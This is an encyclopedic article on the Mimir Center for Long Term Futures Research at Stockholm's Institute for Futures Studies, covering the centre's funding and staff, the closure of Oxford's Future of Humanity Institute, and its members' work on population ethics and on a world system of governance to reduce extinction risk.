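# The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research at Stockholm's Institute for Futures Studies

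## The Institute for Futures Studies and its work on future generations

The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research is a research project at the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) in Stockholm. Its task is basic academic research on the long-term future of civilization. The IFFS *Research projects* page lists its dates as 2023 to 2025. IFFS, which is much larger, is an independent research foundation with roots in a government inquiry of the early 1970s. A little over a hundred people work there, on topics ranging from gang crime and migration to climate policy.

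### From a working group to a foundation

In the late 1960s the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences proposed a Swedish institute for futures studies. Forecasting was then largely the work of American think tanks with ties to the military and industry, such as the RAND Corporation, and the academy's plan met critics on several sides. Andersson (2006), in *Choosing Futures*, describes the quarrel. The mathematician Lars Ingelstam wanted futures studies to serve the public interest, which for him meant the Social Democratic government and its long-term aims. The Liberal Party wanted an institute free of both business and government planning, and the federation of white-collar unions thought the plan gave experts too much say. On 4 May 1971 Prime Minister Olof Palme appointed a working group under Alva Myrdal, a cabinet minister and later a Nobel Peace Prize laureate. (The abstract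 of Andersson's article has 1967 as the year of the appointment; 1971 is the year in the article itself and in the Institute for Futures Studies' *History of the Institute*.)

Myrdal's group published its report, *Att välja framtid* ("Choosing Futures"), in 1972. Its members agreed that a democratic state should represent the unborn, whom they considered the weakest group in society, because the living would not necessarily act with them in mind. The group also wanted futures studies to cover only what political decisions could change, which it thought excluded major changes in the climate. The idea of representing the unborn has lasted, but that limit has not. In the Institute for Futures Studies' annual activity report, *Verksamhetsrapport 2023*, climate ethics had the largest grant among the projects on future generations.

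The government took the group's advice and in 1973 opened a Secretariat for Futures Studies inside the Prime Minister's Office, with Ingelstam as director. Its projects were fairly well funded and had direct access to ministers and members of parliament. In *Framtidens fragmentering*, a doctoral thesis on the secretariat's first decade, Haikola (2023) argues that the projects' outlook shifted with the politics around them. The early researchers assumed that Sweden could plan its own future and to some extent influence that of other countries. By the end of the 1970s, they mostly wrote about international developments to which Sweden could adapt well or badly. A 1979 decision moved the secretariat out of the government to a new research council, and its grants shrank. In 1986 a second official inquiry concluded that the vision of a planned welfare society was no longer viable, and recommended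 a separate foundation with state funding. The government created one in 1987, which was close to what the Liberals had originally asked for.

### Governance and money

The foundation's independence is limited because the government appoints all nine board members. In April 2026 the government made Tobias Krantz, a former minister for higher education and research, chair until the end of 2031, the Institute for Futures Studies announced. Other members come from the Swedish Defence University, the public broadcaster UR and AI Sweden, according to the institute's *Board* page. The board appoints the director, who is both executive and scientific head and writes a research programme for four to six years at a time, according to the institute's *About us* page.

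A director's field therefore strongly influences the institute's research. The economic historian Lena Sommestad, who took over in 1999, built a programme around the ageing population. The sociologist Joakim Palme turned to welfare institutions. Peter Hedström turned to simulation and large databases, in a programme that moved to Linköping University in September 2014. Gustaf Arrhenius, who has been director since 2014, is a professor of practical philosophy specialising in population ethics. Under him, questions about future generations became one of the institute's main themes.

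The research programme grew from 31 people in 2015 to 57 in 2017, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' annual accounts, *Årsredovisning 2017*. As it grew, the yearly state grant stayed at just under SEK 20 million, while external research grants rose from SEK 10.3 million in 2015 to 36.5 million in 2019, according to the institute's *Årsredovisning 2019*.

In 2019 the institute set SEK 32.4 million of costs against the state grant, mostly for premises, administration, computing, communications and management. Only SEK 4.6 million was for research. The grant did not cover all of these costs, and administrative fees of SEK 7.3 million on outside grants helped to fill the gap. Researchers bring their own funding or apply for it together with the institute. On its *Funding* page, the institute still describes competitive outside grants as its main source of income. It also lists the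 state grant and commissions from government agencies.

Research activity continued to grow, from SEK 62 million in 2023 to SEK 74 million in 2024, when the institute had 74 projects under way and 108 employees, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Verksamhetsrapport 2024* (2025). These headcounts overstate the institute's size because many of the staff are part-time. In 2019, its 97 employees amounted to 47 full-time posts. The Mimir Center's funding of SEK 11.2 million over three years was, per year, about a twentieth of the institute's 2024 research activity. The institute has since received larger grants, including SEK 40 million in 2025 for the programme Mistra Clean, for which the environmental research foundation Mistra (2026) lists IFFS as host.

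### How to value people who do not yet exist

Longtermism is the view that people today should give great weight to how their actions affect the far future. Much of the discussion about it concerns existential risk, the risk that humanity permanently loses most of its potential or dies out. The risk of dying out is called extinction risk.

The far future can dominate the calculation, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a measure lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, it saves 8 million of the roughly 8 billion people now alive. If a surviving humanity would go on to produce another 10 trillion people, it also adds 10 billion future lives in expectation, more than a thousand times as many. Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. One of its questions is whether it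 is a gain that these future people exist, or only a gain for them if they happen to exist.

One possible world has 10 billion people at welfare 100, which stands for an excellent life. Another has 10 trillion people at welfare 1, barely above the zero point at which a life stops being worth living. Three simple views rank these worlds as follows.

| View | 10 billion people at 100 | 10 trillion people at 1 | Better world |
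|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | The larger |
| Average welfare | 100 | 1 | The smaller |
| Total welfare above a critical level of 10 | 900 billion | −90 trillion | The smaller |

On the total view, the crowded, drab world is ten times as good. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion, and most people's first reaction is to look for a view that avoids it. The average view does, but it can favor adding miserable lives over adding lives that are worth living. Adding 10 billion people at 1 to the 10 billion at 100 lowers the average to 50.5, while adding 1 billion people at −10, whose lives are worse than nothing, lowers it only to 90. A critical-level view has the same problem. With the level at 10, ten extra people at welfare 5 count as −50, while one extra person at −5 counts as only −15.

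Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems to the effect that no repair will work. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) he showed that no ranking of populations by their welfare can meet all of these conditions:

- If two populations are equally large and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
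- Adding a large enough group with excellent lives, plus one person whose life is slightly worse than nothing, is at least as good as adding equally many people whose lives are barely worth living.
- The ranking does not lead to the repugnant conclusion.
- It is never better to add people with lives worse than nothing than to add people with lives worth living.
- A population with perfect equality is never worse than an equally large one with inequality and less welfare in total.

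The theorem is powerful because each of its conditions looks modest on its own. In an interview with the Institute for Futures Studies, Arrhenius concludes that people's considered basic values in this field contradict each other, and so cannot guide action as they stand.

One reply is to give up the fourth condition. In a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh, Tännsjö et al., 2021), 29 philosophers and economists held that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. In their favor, nobody can picture 10 trillion lives, so intuitions about such a world are poor evidence. The reply will not persuade someone who is surer that the conclusion is false than of any of the other conditions, and the theorem gives no way to settle that disagreement. The disagreement matters a great deal for longtermism. Anyone who accepts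 the total view must count extinction as the loss of every worthwhile life that would have followed, however modest. With a critical level, the size of the loss depends on how good those lives would have been, and a long future of drab lives could even be worse than no future at all.

### Climate ethics, population and longtermism

From 2018 to 2023, the institute studied how these problems arise in climate policy, in a programme called Climate Ethics and Future Generations. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish research foundation, paid SEK 40.93 million for it, and about thirty researchers took part, including John Broome, Partha Dasgupta and Hilary Greaves. Climate decisions raise the population problem directly, because they affect who will exist, how many people there will be, and how well they will live.

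Four members of the programme, Malcolm Fairbrother, Arrhenius, Krister Bykvist and Tim Campbell, asked people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China about policies that would limit climate change or reduce public debt. Respondents generally wanted to benefit future generations and said they were willing to pay, though survey answers may not predict how people would respond to an actual tax. Their willingness depended heavily on whether they trusted institutions and politicians to carry the policies through. Respondents who expected living standards to rise were also more willing to pay than those who expected them to fall. Economists usually reason the other way, that if later generations will be richer, there is less reason to make sacrifices for them. The researchers suspect that trust matters here too, and that pessimists expect corrupt or incompetent leaders to waste what people give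 up.

The same four then put a standard puzzle of population ethics to lay people in *Laymen and the Mere Addition Paradox*. In scenario A, a small group has a high quality of life. In B, a much larger group has a lower but still acceptable quality of life. In A+, a small minority has a high quality of life and a large majority has a very low one. Many philosophers feel drawn to three judgements that together form a contradiction: A+ is at least as good as A, since it only adds people; B is better than A+, since most people are better off; and A is better than B.

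Respondents mostly escaped it by rejecting the first judgement, since they clearly preferred A to both of the others. This lends some support to the philosophers who do the same, though how much is debatable. The people added in A+ are both badly off and much worse off than the rest, so the comparison with A does not separate a dislike of poor lives from a dislike of inequality. Rejecting the first judgement also raises a problem, because if the added lives are worth living and nobody else loses anything, it is hard to say for whom A+ is worse.

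Bykvist thinks that policy need not wait for a solution. If a government is unsure whether additional happy lives make the world better or make no difference, it should prefer the measure that leads to more of them, because that could make the world better and could not make it worse. This is a useful way around the theorems, but it works only if those are the only two possibilities under consideration. Anyone who gives some weight to a fairly high critical level has to allow that extra lives could make things worse. The argument also assumes that the measure puts no extra burden on people already alive.

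In a smaller project, with SEK 6.5 million from the Global Challenges Foundation, researchers studied how many people the earth can support and at what standard of living. They used the identity *I = P × A × T*, in which environmental impact equals population times affluence (output per person) times technology (impact per unit of output). They assumed that the world population would grow by about 20 percent by 2100 and that the economy would become 4.5 times as large. Just to keep emissions constant, emissions per unit of output would then have to fall to about 22 percent of today's figure.

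The environmental engineer Emma Engström and her colleagues solved the identity for *T*, emissions per unit of output, in a middle scenario from the UN's climate panel, and found that it has to be close to zero by 2100. That scenario still ends in 2.7 degrees of warming. Fewer births would help very little in time, because population policies take fifty years or more to have a noticeable effect. In the longer run, the worry may instead be population decline. The project ended in 2024 with the conclusion that the world population could begin an exponential decline as early as 2060, and Arrhenius wrote that the world has no plan for this.

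Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, also led a project at the institute called Longtermism, from 2022 to 2023, with SEK 2.11 million from the National Philanthropic Trust. It examined whether decisions can take account of consequences that arrive long after the decision-makers are dead. The institute described the project's aims, but no findings, in its report for 2023. Greaves and William MacAskill had already argued in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. The weak point of this argument is prediction. A future of trillions of people gives a reason to choose one policy over another only if someone can tell, at least roughly, which policy will make that future better, and for most policies no one can predict the effects a thousand years out. Preventing extinction looks like an exception, because its effect does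 not fade with time.

By 2023, IFFS had a director who worked on the value of future lives, a large programme on the subject that was ending, and a group of researchers used to working on it together. Six of the nine people IFFS listed for the Mimir Center that year had also belonged to the climate ethics programme.

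## How the centre was funded, staffed and led

### A grant with no named donor

A single grant of SEK 11.2 million funded the Mimir Center from 2023 to 2025. That is about SEK 3.7 million a year if the centre spent it evenly.

This was more money per year than any of the institute's other projects on future generations had in 2024. The closest was a study of public-private partnerships for the UN's development goals, which had SEK 20 million over six years. The institute's largest grants went to other subjects. For example, the sociologist Jan O. Jonsson had SEK 40.3 million from the European Research Council for a five-year study of inequality and integration among schoolchildren.

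In its Swedish reports, the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) calls the money a contribution *förmedlat av* Effective Giving, meaning that Effective Giving passed it on or arranged it. On its English page, *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research*, IFFS says the funding came "through" Effective Giving. Both phrases suggest that the money came from someone else, but IFFS names no donor.

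Effective Giving began in the Netherlands and advises wealthy people on where their donations will do the most good. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to answer that question with evidence and argument and has provided much of the private money for longtermist research. The grant could have come from one or several of Effective Giving's clients.

IFFS had taken money of this kind before. The National Philanthropic Trust, an American charity that manages accounts from which private donors recommend grants, paid for Hilary Greaves's Longtermism project. There too, IFFS names the intermediary but not the donor. The practice is legal and common, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the donor had a stake in the answers, as they could with a state research council that publishes its calls and decisions.

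### Nine members, most of them philosophers

IFFS lists nine people for the centre, including both leaders, and seven of the nine are philosophers. Most of them had other work at the institute in the same years.

| Member | Field | Other work, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Karim Jebari | Philosophy | Storage of nuclear waste; AI in the public sector |
| Joe Roussos | Philosophy | Leader of a project on experts in crises |
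| Gustaf Arrhenius | Practical philosophy | Director of IFFS |
| Andrea Asker | Philosophy | Decision theory and climate change |
| Tim Campbell | Philosophy | Ethics of coordination |
| Emma Engström | Environmental modelling | The spread of AI; AI in the public sector |
| Julia Mosquera | Philosophy | Emotions about climate change |
| Anders Sandberg | Computer science | FHI in Oxford, until April 2024 |
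| H. Orri Stefánsson | Practical philosophy | Ethics of transformative choices, from 2025 |

The grant could not have paid for nine full-time employees. In 2024 IFFS had about SEK 0.7 million of research activity per employee, including part-timers. At that rate, the grant's SEK 3.7 million a year would cover five or six average employees, and fewer if they worked full-time. The members must have divided their time between the centre and other grants. Roussos, for instance, had SEK 4.1 million from the Swedish Research Council for the project on experts, which runs until 2026. In practice, the centre was therefore a shared programme among colleagues, most of whom already worked in the same building.

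The centre's grant period began in 2023, but its launch workshop was not held until 11 and 12 December of that year. Roussos organised it with Julia Adler, who is not listed as a member but also helped to run a later workshop. Over a day and a half, the members presented their research programme, heard invited talks and discussed how to develop the centre.

The guest list for the launch shows which circles the centre wanted to join. Constantin Arnscheidt and Lara Mani came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Jeff Sebo works on the moral status of animals and AI systems. David Thorstad, a philosopher and one of longtermism's most persistent academic critics, is known for arguing that longtermists overestimate the value of reducing existential risk. His invitation is some evidence that the centre did not simply set out to confirm its donor's presumed views.

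### From Jebari to Roussos

Jebari, the first leader, received a doctorate in philosophy from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm in 2014 and has published on existential risk, bioethics, demography and game theory. He often appears on Swedish radio and television. Roussos trained in theoretical physics at Cambridge before moving to philosophy, and received a doctorate from the London School of Economics in 2020. He studies uncertainty, including how climate scientists use models they know to be imperfect and how experts who disagree with one another should advise politicians. He joined IFFS as a postdoctoral researcher in the climate ethics programme.

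It is unclear when Roussos took over. The Institute for Futures Studies' report for 2024, with a foreword from spring 2025, still names Jebari as leader, but this may be out of date. The entry on the centre is copied from the previous year's report and still describes Mimir as a "planned" research environment, a year after its launch. If the name was current, the change came in 2025 or later.

The Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study (SCAS) in Uppsala, where Roussos has a fellowship, lists leading the Mimir Center among his earlier work at IFFS in its biography for the academic year 2025–26, *Joe Roussos*. This sets a later limit on the date, which is most likely some time in 2025, near the end of the grant, though 2024 is possible.

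IFFS gives no reason for the change. Jebari stayed at the institute and remained a member of the centre. From 2024 he was also part of a six-year project on AI in public administration, led by the political scientist Eva Erman. That work may have left him less time to run Mimir, though this is only a guess.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The centre's best-known member, Sandberg, spent most of his career at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford University in 2005, and over the next two decades its small staff did much to turn existential risk, AI safety and longtermism into academic subjects. FHI attracted large private donations, but it belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and needed the faculty's approval to hire people and raise money.

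In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from recruiting or seeking new funds, and it shrank as people left. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

FHI blamed the faculty, citing growing "administrative headwinds" in a farewell statement on its website. Sandberg gave a fuller account in FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005–2024*, where he described a slow suffocation by bureaucracy. The institute liked to move fast and improvise, while the faculty had rigid rules and made decisions slowly. One administrator invented a joke unit of work, the "Oxford", equal to the 308 emails that had to be read and written to get one small grant paid into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it.

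Sandberg conceded that FHI was partly to blame, because it had invested too little in university politics and in good relations with its faculty. This makes his account more believable, though he is still an interested party.

An Oxford spokesperson said the university regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided to close FHI after such a review. The university acknowledged FHI's contribution to an emerging field and expected other Oxford researchers to continue the work. The faculty never publicly explained the freeze.

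Some press coverage linked the closure to a scandal in January 2023, when a racist email that Bostrom had written in the 1990s came to light and he apologised. The scandal cannot have caused the freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier. It may have made the decision of late 2023 easier, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing the faculty's reasons.

### Sandberg's move to Stockholm

Sandberg was affiliated with the Stockholm institute before FHI closed. His biography for the Nobel Prize's 2022 *Nobel Week Dialogue* listed him as a research associate of the institute, alongside his post at FHI. An associate is usually an outside collaborator, and Sandberg had several such ties at the time.

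On 13 May 2023 Sandberg and Jebari spoke at Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, at a meeting held under the names of FHI and its counterpart in Cambridge. A report by the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) lists Sandberg's talk, on existential risks and justice, among those its own researchers gave that year. It also lists him as a Mimir member and a participant in the December launch. IFFS must have finished the report after the end of 2023, since its press list runs to 30 December, but the launch took place four months before FHI closed.

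The IFFS press lists for 2023 include no foreign coverage of Sandberg, although he was often in the international media. For 2024 they include 25 items on foreign websites, starting with a *Forbes* article of 25 January. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the institute began treating him as one of its own researchers around the turn of the year, shortly after Oxford decided to let the FHI contracts lapse. Someone may simply have added his name to a press-monitoring service.

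After the closure, Sandberg was visibly involved in the centre. In June 2024 he joined a Mimir workshop in Stockholm on animals, space and long-term wellbeing. The same month he travelled to Hong Kong with Jebari, Roussos, Mosquera and Adler for a meeting with the catastrophic risk centre at Lingnan University. *Neurotech*, an undated episode of the podcast unNatural Selection, introduces him as a researcher at the centre. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Anders Sandberg* page refers to his Oxford post in the past tense.

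These sources do not show when Sandberg started working for IFFS or whether the Mimir grant paid his salary. They do show that he had been linked with the institute for more than a year when FHI closed, and that he already belonged to Mimir. The closure probably made this side affiliation his main one. The centre did not result from the closure, since it already had its funding in 2023.

### Was it an heir to FHI?

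In April 2024 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who has written widely on the risks of AI, named the Mimir Center among the institutes that FHI had helped to inspire. Calling the centre FHI's successor would be less accurate, because a successor normally takes over people, projects or money. Only one of the centre's nine members, Sandberg, came from FHI's staff, and six had come through the Institute for Futures Studies' own climate ethics programme.

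The Centre for the Governance of AI has a much stronger claim. It began as a research group inside FHI and became an independent non-profit in 2021, which put it beyond the reach of the faculty's freeze. It took over FHI's work on how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, along with the people who did it. Bostrom, FHI's founder, went on to the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a non-profit much smaller than FHI. He continues to write there about FHI's original subject, the largest questions in humanity's future.

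The Cambridge centre, which dates from 2012, is better described as a sibling because it has its own founders and university. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, worked on the philosophical and economic foundations of longtermism, with Greaves as its first director. Of these centres, it was the closest to Mimir in method, since both relied on academic philosophers writing for journals. It might have become the natural home for such work at Oxford after FHI, but it closed in 2025.

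Mimir never had enough money to replace FHI. In 2018 the American funder Open Philanthropy committed up to £13.3 million to FHI. The whole Mimir grant was worth around £850,000 at 2023 exchange rates, or about a fifteenth of that. But Mimir did have a supportive host, which FHI lacked in its last years. The director of IFFS was a member of the centre, and the institute was used to relying on outside grants. Such support protects a small group from the kind of conflict that ended FHI, but the group still needs new funding for salaries when a grant runs out.

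### After 2025

The Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) lists the centre as running until 2025. On his IFFS page, Karim Jebari writes that he "recently led" Mimir and describes its research in the past tense. He also writes that he is still developing an educational board game within Mimir to explain research findings to policymakers. The main project therefore appears to be over, though at least one part has continued. This would not be unusual for IFFS, whose population project officially ran from 2021 to 2023 but presented its final results in April 2024.

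Six of the nine Mimir members now also belong to a newer and larger venture, PRESCIENT (Centre for Prediction, Research and Evaluation of Societal Consequences in Emerging New Technologies). Arrhenius and the sociologist Pontus Strimling lead it, and its sixteen other researchers include Engström, Jebari, Roussos, Sandberg and Stefánsson. The three Mimir members who are not part of PRESCIENT are Asker, Campbell and Mosquera.

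The Institute for Futures Studies' *PRESCIENT* page sets out four kinds of work:

- Forecasts of how new technologies, AI above all, will affect jobs, the economy, inequality and social cohesion, with explicit margins of uncertainty.
- Ethics, political theory and decision theory, to assess which of the possible outcomes are acceptable and how to decide when the risks are unknown.
- Scenarios and policy recommendations for decision-makers in Sweden, the EU and elsewhere.
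- A laboratory where engineers and researchers build open-source models, simulations and other tools that outside partners can test.

The plan is for researchers to spot a coming problem, economists to estimate its size, ethicists to assess it and engineers to build a prototype of a solution. IFFS wants long-term grants to cover most of the costs, and strict neutrality clauses in joint projects with industry. It names Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the security company Recorded Future as partners for access to AI research. It plans to measure success partly by how often laws and government papers cite the centre's work and how many people use its software.

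IFFS does not call PRESCIENT the successor to Mimir, although their staff overlap, and its description of the new centre does not mention Mimir. Mimir's purpose was basic research on the long-term future of civilization, whereas PRESCIENT studies emerging technologies, looks decades ahead at most, and has to produce things that officials and companies can use.

PRESCIENT seems to have come out of work elsewhere in the institute. Nine of its eighteen researchers, including Strimling, were already working on IFFS projects about the social effects of new technology in 2024 or had one due to start in 2025. Only two of those nine, Engström and Jebari, belonged to Mimir. The other Mimir philosophers can keep working on uncertainty and future risks in PRESCIENT, but on a much shorter timescale than at Mimir.

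## What the centre set out to study and what it found

The Institute for Futures Studies lists six themes for the Mimir Center: the management of space; the climate crisis, planetary boundaries and systemic vulnerabilities; stagnation, social collapse and enduring disorder; relations between humans and animals; decision-making under great uncertainty; and personal identity and emulated minds, which are detailed computer simulations of particular brains. The members covered these themes very unevenly. Their most developed result, a working paper on whether world governance would protect humanity from extinction, does not fit neatly under any of the six.

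### Work on the six themes

Members published two papers about space in 2024. Karim Jebari wrote about the ethics of using pantropy, which means altering human beings to suit another planet, in the colonization of Mars. Jebari and Andrea Asker also wrote "Saved by the Dark Forest", about the danger that two civilizations attack each other only because each fears that the other will strike first. The paper argues that the existence of many extraterrestrial civilizations can prevent this. The publication list in the Institute for Futures Studies' report for 2024 does not credit either paper to a project, so only their subject and authors link them to Mimir.

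Members' closest work on planetary boundaries came out of the institute's population project. Jebari and Emma Engström imagined a year 2100 in which the world produces 50 percent more food with less damage to the environment, and worked backwards to see what technology could contribute. They looked at vertical farms, crops with more efficient photosynthesis and realistic meat substitutes. They estimated that adopting all three widely across the world would cut the land used for food by 54 percent, the water by 32 percent and nutrient pollution by 46 percent. Meat substitutes had by far the largest effect. The figures are estimates of what is possible rather than forecasts, since the scenario requires plenty of cheap fossil-free electricity, and Jebari expects farm subsidies and the status of meat to slow the change.

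In a May 2026 lecture on unlikely climate catastrophes, Gustaf Arrhenius said that people insure their houses even though a fire is improbable, and that climate policy should likewise consider more than the most likely outcome. The lecture drew on a survey of about 9,000 people in 14 countries. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The climate debate underestimates the risk of catastrophic outcomes* (2026) summarises the survey but does not mention Mimir. Only 3 percent of the most worried respondents had low support for climate measures, compared with 41 percent of the least worried. Arrhenius concludes that fear does not paralyse people, though the survey cannot show that fear caused their support.

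The theme of humans and animals led to the June 2024 workshop and a lecture by Jebari. According to its announcement, the lecture would introduce the centre and discuss which animals can feel pain, how sentience varies between species and stages of life, and what this implies for space settlement. If insects or young fish can suffer, a space settlement that farms them for food might contain far more suffering animals than people.

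Joe Roussos took up great uncertainty in a talk in Hong Kong the same month, based on a paper in progress. Longtermists often answer doubts about the far future by saying that they deal only in probabilities. They give an outcome a reasonable probability and argue from there. Roussos told the Institute for Futures Studies that there is no reason to take such arguments seriously, because people are demonstrably bad even at identifying the outcomes that deserve a probability. This goes deeper than the usual complaint that the numbers are guesses. Someone in 1850 could have estimated the chance of a great war, but not of a nuclear winter, and a calculation that omits the most important outcome can recommend the wrong action. (The interview also states that Roussos led the centre in 2024, so the change of leader came no later than that year.)

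The centre has no known paper or talk on stagnation and social collapse, or on personal identity and emulated minds, though unpublished work may exist. Jebari's board game for policymakers does not belong to a single theme.

### Where AI comes in

AI is not a separate theme, but it comes up in connection with emulated minds and in the working paper, where an AI arms race is one of the dangers that world governance might reduce.

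IFFS has separate grants for most of its AI research. Eva Erman has SEK 17.4 million for 2024–2030 to study when public authorities can legitimately use AI, and Moa Bursell has SEK 4.7 million for 2022–2027 to compare automated assessments of job applicants with those of professional recruiters. Anandi Hattiangadi has SEK 5 million for 2025–2028 to work out what artificial general intelligence is. She argued in a seminar published by IFFS in October 2025 that a machine could mimic intelligent behaviour without any capacity for moral action.

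Jebari's work on hidden assumptions in the superintelligence debate would have suited Mimir well, but even that belongs to Erman's project, according to Jebari's page at the Institute for Futures Studies.

### The time of perils

Many researchers who worry about extinction believe that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, divide this time of perils hypothesis into two claims:

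- Extinction risk is higher now than it has ever been in human history.
- If humanity survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall drastically and permanently.

Few people dispute that the risk has risen. Jebari and Adler try to defend the much more controversial prediction that it will fall.

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe in this century at about 1 in 6. If that risk stays constant, the chance of avoiding one for ten centuries is (5/6)¹⁰, or 16 percent, so the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years is 84 percent. Jebari and Adler treat this as the chance of extinction, which is somewhat too high because Ord's estimate also includes an irreversible collapse of civilization.

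With a constant risk *r* per century, humanity can expect to complete (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, including this one. For *r* = 1/6 that is 5. If someone removed all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries, humanity would be certain to complete this century and could expect 5 more after it, or 6 in all. Preventing a one-in-six chance of catastrophe would therefore add only one century to the expected future. That is still very valuable, because billions of people live in a century, but it is far less than the astronomical value some longtermists have in mind. Bostrom has suggested that our supercluster of galaxies could hold 10²³ people.

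The result changes if the risk later falls. Suppose, using figures that are not from the paper, that the risk stays at 1/6 per century for two centuries and then drops permanently to 0.1 percent. Humanity has a 25/36 chance of surviving the first two centuries and, if it does, can expect 999 more. The expected total is 5/6 + 25/36 + (25/36 × 999), or about 695 centuries. Removing this century's risk raises it to 1 + 5/6 + (5/6 × 999), or about 834, a gain of about 139 centuries.

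In both cases the act makes the expected future a fifth longer. It is worth far more in the second case only because that future is far longer. This is awkward for people who think extinction risk is high, because unless they have a reason to expect the risk to fall, their pessimism makes preventing extinction today less valuable.

### How world governance could lower the risk

Jebari and Adler expect extinction risk to fall because they think humanity will probably live under a world system of governance. They mean global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A close union of sovereign states would qualify, as would a world state with a monopoly on force. Since a system must reduce war to count, part of their conclusion is true by definition. The open questions are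 whether such a system will ever exist and how much it would reduce extinction risk.

Fewer wars between great powers would reduce the risk of weapons of mass destruction being used on a huge scale. Jebari and Adler think that only such a war could plausibly threaten the human species, not terrorist attacks or small conflicts. They think even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan with today's arsenals would be unlikely to cause a nuclear winter severe enough for extinction.

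Great powers also create danger without fighting, because they compete for security. The Soviet biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox for use as a weapon, and one of its facilities accidentally released anthrax in 1979. The American nuclear programme was also reckless, and in both cases fear of the rival outweighed concern for safety.

An AI arms race would work the same way. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to develop and deploy AI before anyone has tested it properly. Its rivals have the same reason, so all of them may take risks that each would rather avoid. World governance would remove much of the fear, and it could also enforce common rules, which no state can do now. Researchers would still have to work out how to make AI systems safe, but they would have more time to do so.

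Third, better cooperation could reduce the risk. World institutions could tax or sanction countries that leave others to cut emissions, and prevent the hoarding of tests and protective equipment that made the covid-19 pandemic worse. They could also make some protective technology safer to build. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the danger in a divided world, because it could also be used to push them towards Earth. Finally, states could spend less on their armed forces, which cost USD 2.4 trillion in 2023, though they might not use the savings to reduce other risks.

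### Why such a system might emerge

Jebari and Adler look for support in the three main schools of international relations.

Realists think that states put survival first, because no higher authority protects them. Most early realists rejected the idea of a world state, but some changed their minds because of nuclear weapons. James Burnham argued in 1947 that these weapons would either destroy civilization or lead to a world empire that controlled them all. Daniel Deudney expects security to come from a looser arrangement, in which states can use their most destructive weapons only if several separate authorities agree.

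Constructivists give more weight to ideas such as honour. Alexander Wendt argues that people and states want recognition as equals so much that they sometimes risk their security for it. Unequal recognition does not last, because those denied recognition keep fighting for it, and those who receive it get little satisfaction from the respect of people they look down on. States that recognise each other fight more limited wars and later join forces against aggressors. But as long as any state can leave this arrangement, nobody's recognition is secure. Wendt concludes that only a world state would be stable, and guesses that one will emerge within about 200 years.

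Liberals point to trade, institutions and democracy. Trade gives states more to lose from war and creates a demand for common rules. International institutions are hard to set up but easy to maintain, so states tend to stay in them. Democracies rarely fight one another, and some liberals, such as Francis Fukuyama, expect democracy to spread everywhere. On this view, these forces would together lead to something like a worldwide European Union.

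Jebari and Adler picked scholars from each of three rival schools who expect some form of world governance, but other scholars disagree, so the schools do not quite make the same prediction. The realist John Mearsheimer holds that institutions only reflect the interests of powerful states, so states that value their independence will not submit to them. He also thinks that no state can conquer the world, because oceans make it too hard to use military force far from home. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberattacks have made oceans less of a barrier. Their only reply on institutions is that liberals dispute Mearsheimer's view, which does not answer the more serious half of his objection.

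They also consider whether world governance might come too late. Only Wendt gives a date, so they extrapolate from the past fifty years. In that time, global trade grew from about 25 to 63 percent of world output, and states founded bodies such as the International Criminal Court. From these trends, they expect world governance to take centuries rather than millennia to develop.

Fifty years is a short period for such a long forecast, and the trend may already be weakening. At an IFFS seminar in 2024, the sociologist Erez Maggor described how belief in inevitable globalization was giving way to support for domestic industry. In the institute's report for that year, Arrhenius wrote that Europe was in its worst security crisis since the Second World War. Wendt expects some setbacks, so these do not refute him, but they make an early date less likely.

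The longer a world state takes to form, the less likely humanity is to survive until then. At a risk of 1/6 per century, humanity has a 69 percent chance of surviving for two centuries, 40 percent for five and 16 percent for ten. Even Wendt's 200 years could be far too long for AI, because states might race to build dangerous systems in the coming decades, before a world state exists to restrain them.

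### Would the risk fall far enough?

David Thorstad, the critic of longtermism who attended the centre's launch, has argued that almost nobody has properly defended the time of perils hypothesis. Jebari and Adler say he finds little in the literature beyond vague mechanisms such as growing wisdom. They agree with him and offer their paper as a better defence.

Thorstad has also briefly considered world unity and doubts that it would do enough to prevent extinction. A world government would have reason to protect everyone, not only the citizens of one country. But the United States already has 4.2 percent of the world's population and China 17 percent, so on this reasoning a world government would have only about twenty times the American government's incentive to prevent extinction and about six times the Chinese government's. Thorstad does not think this should reassure anyone who believes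 the risk is high.

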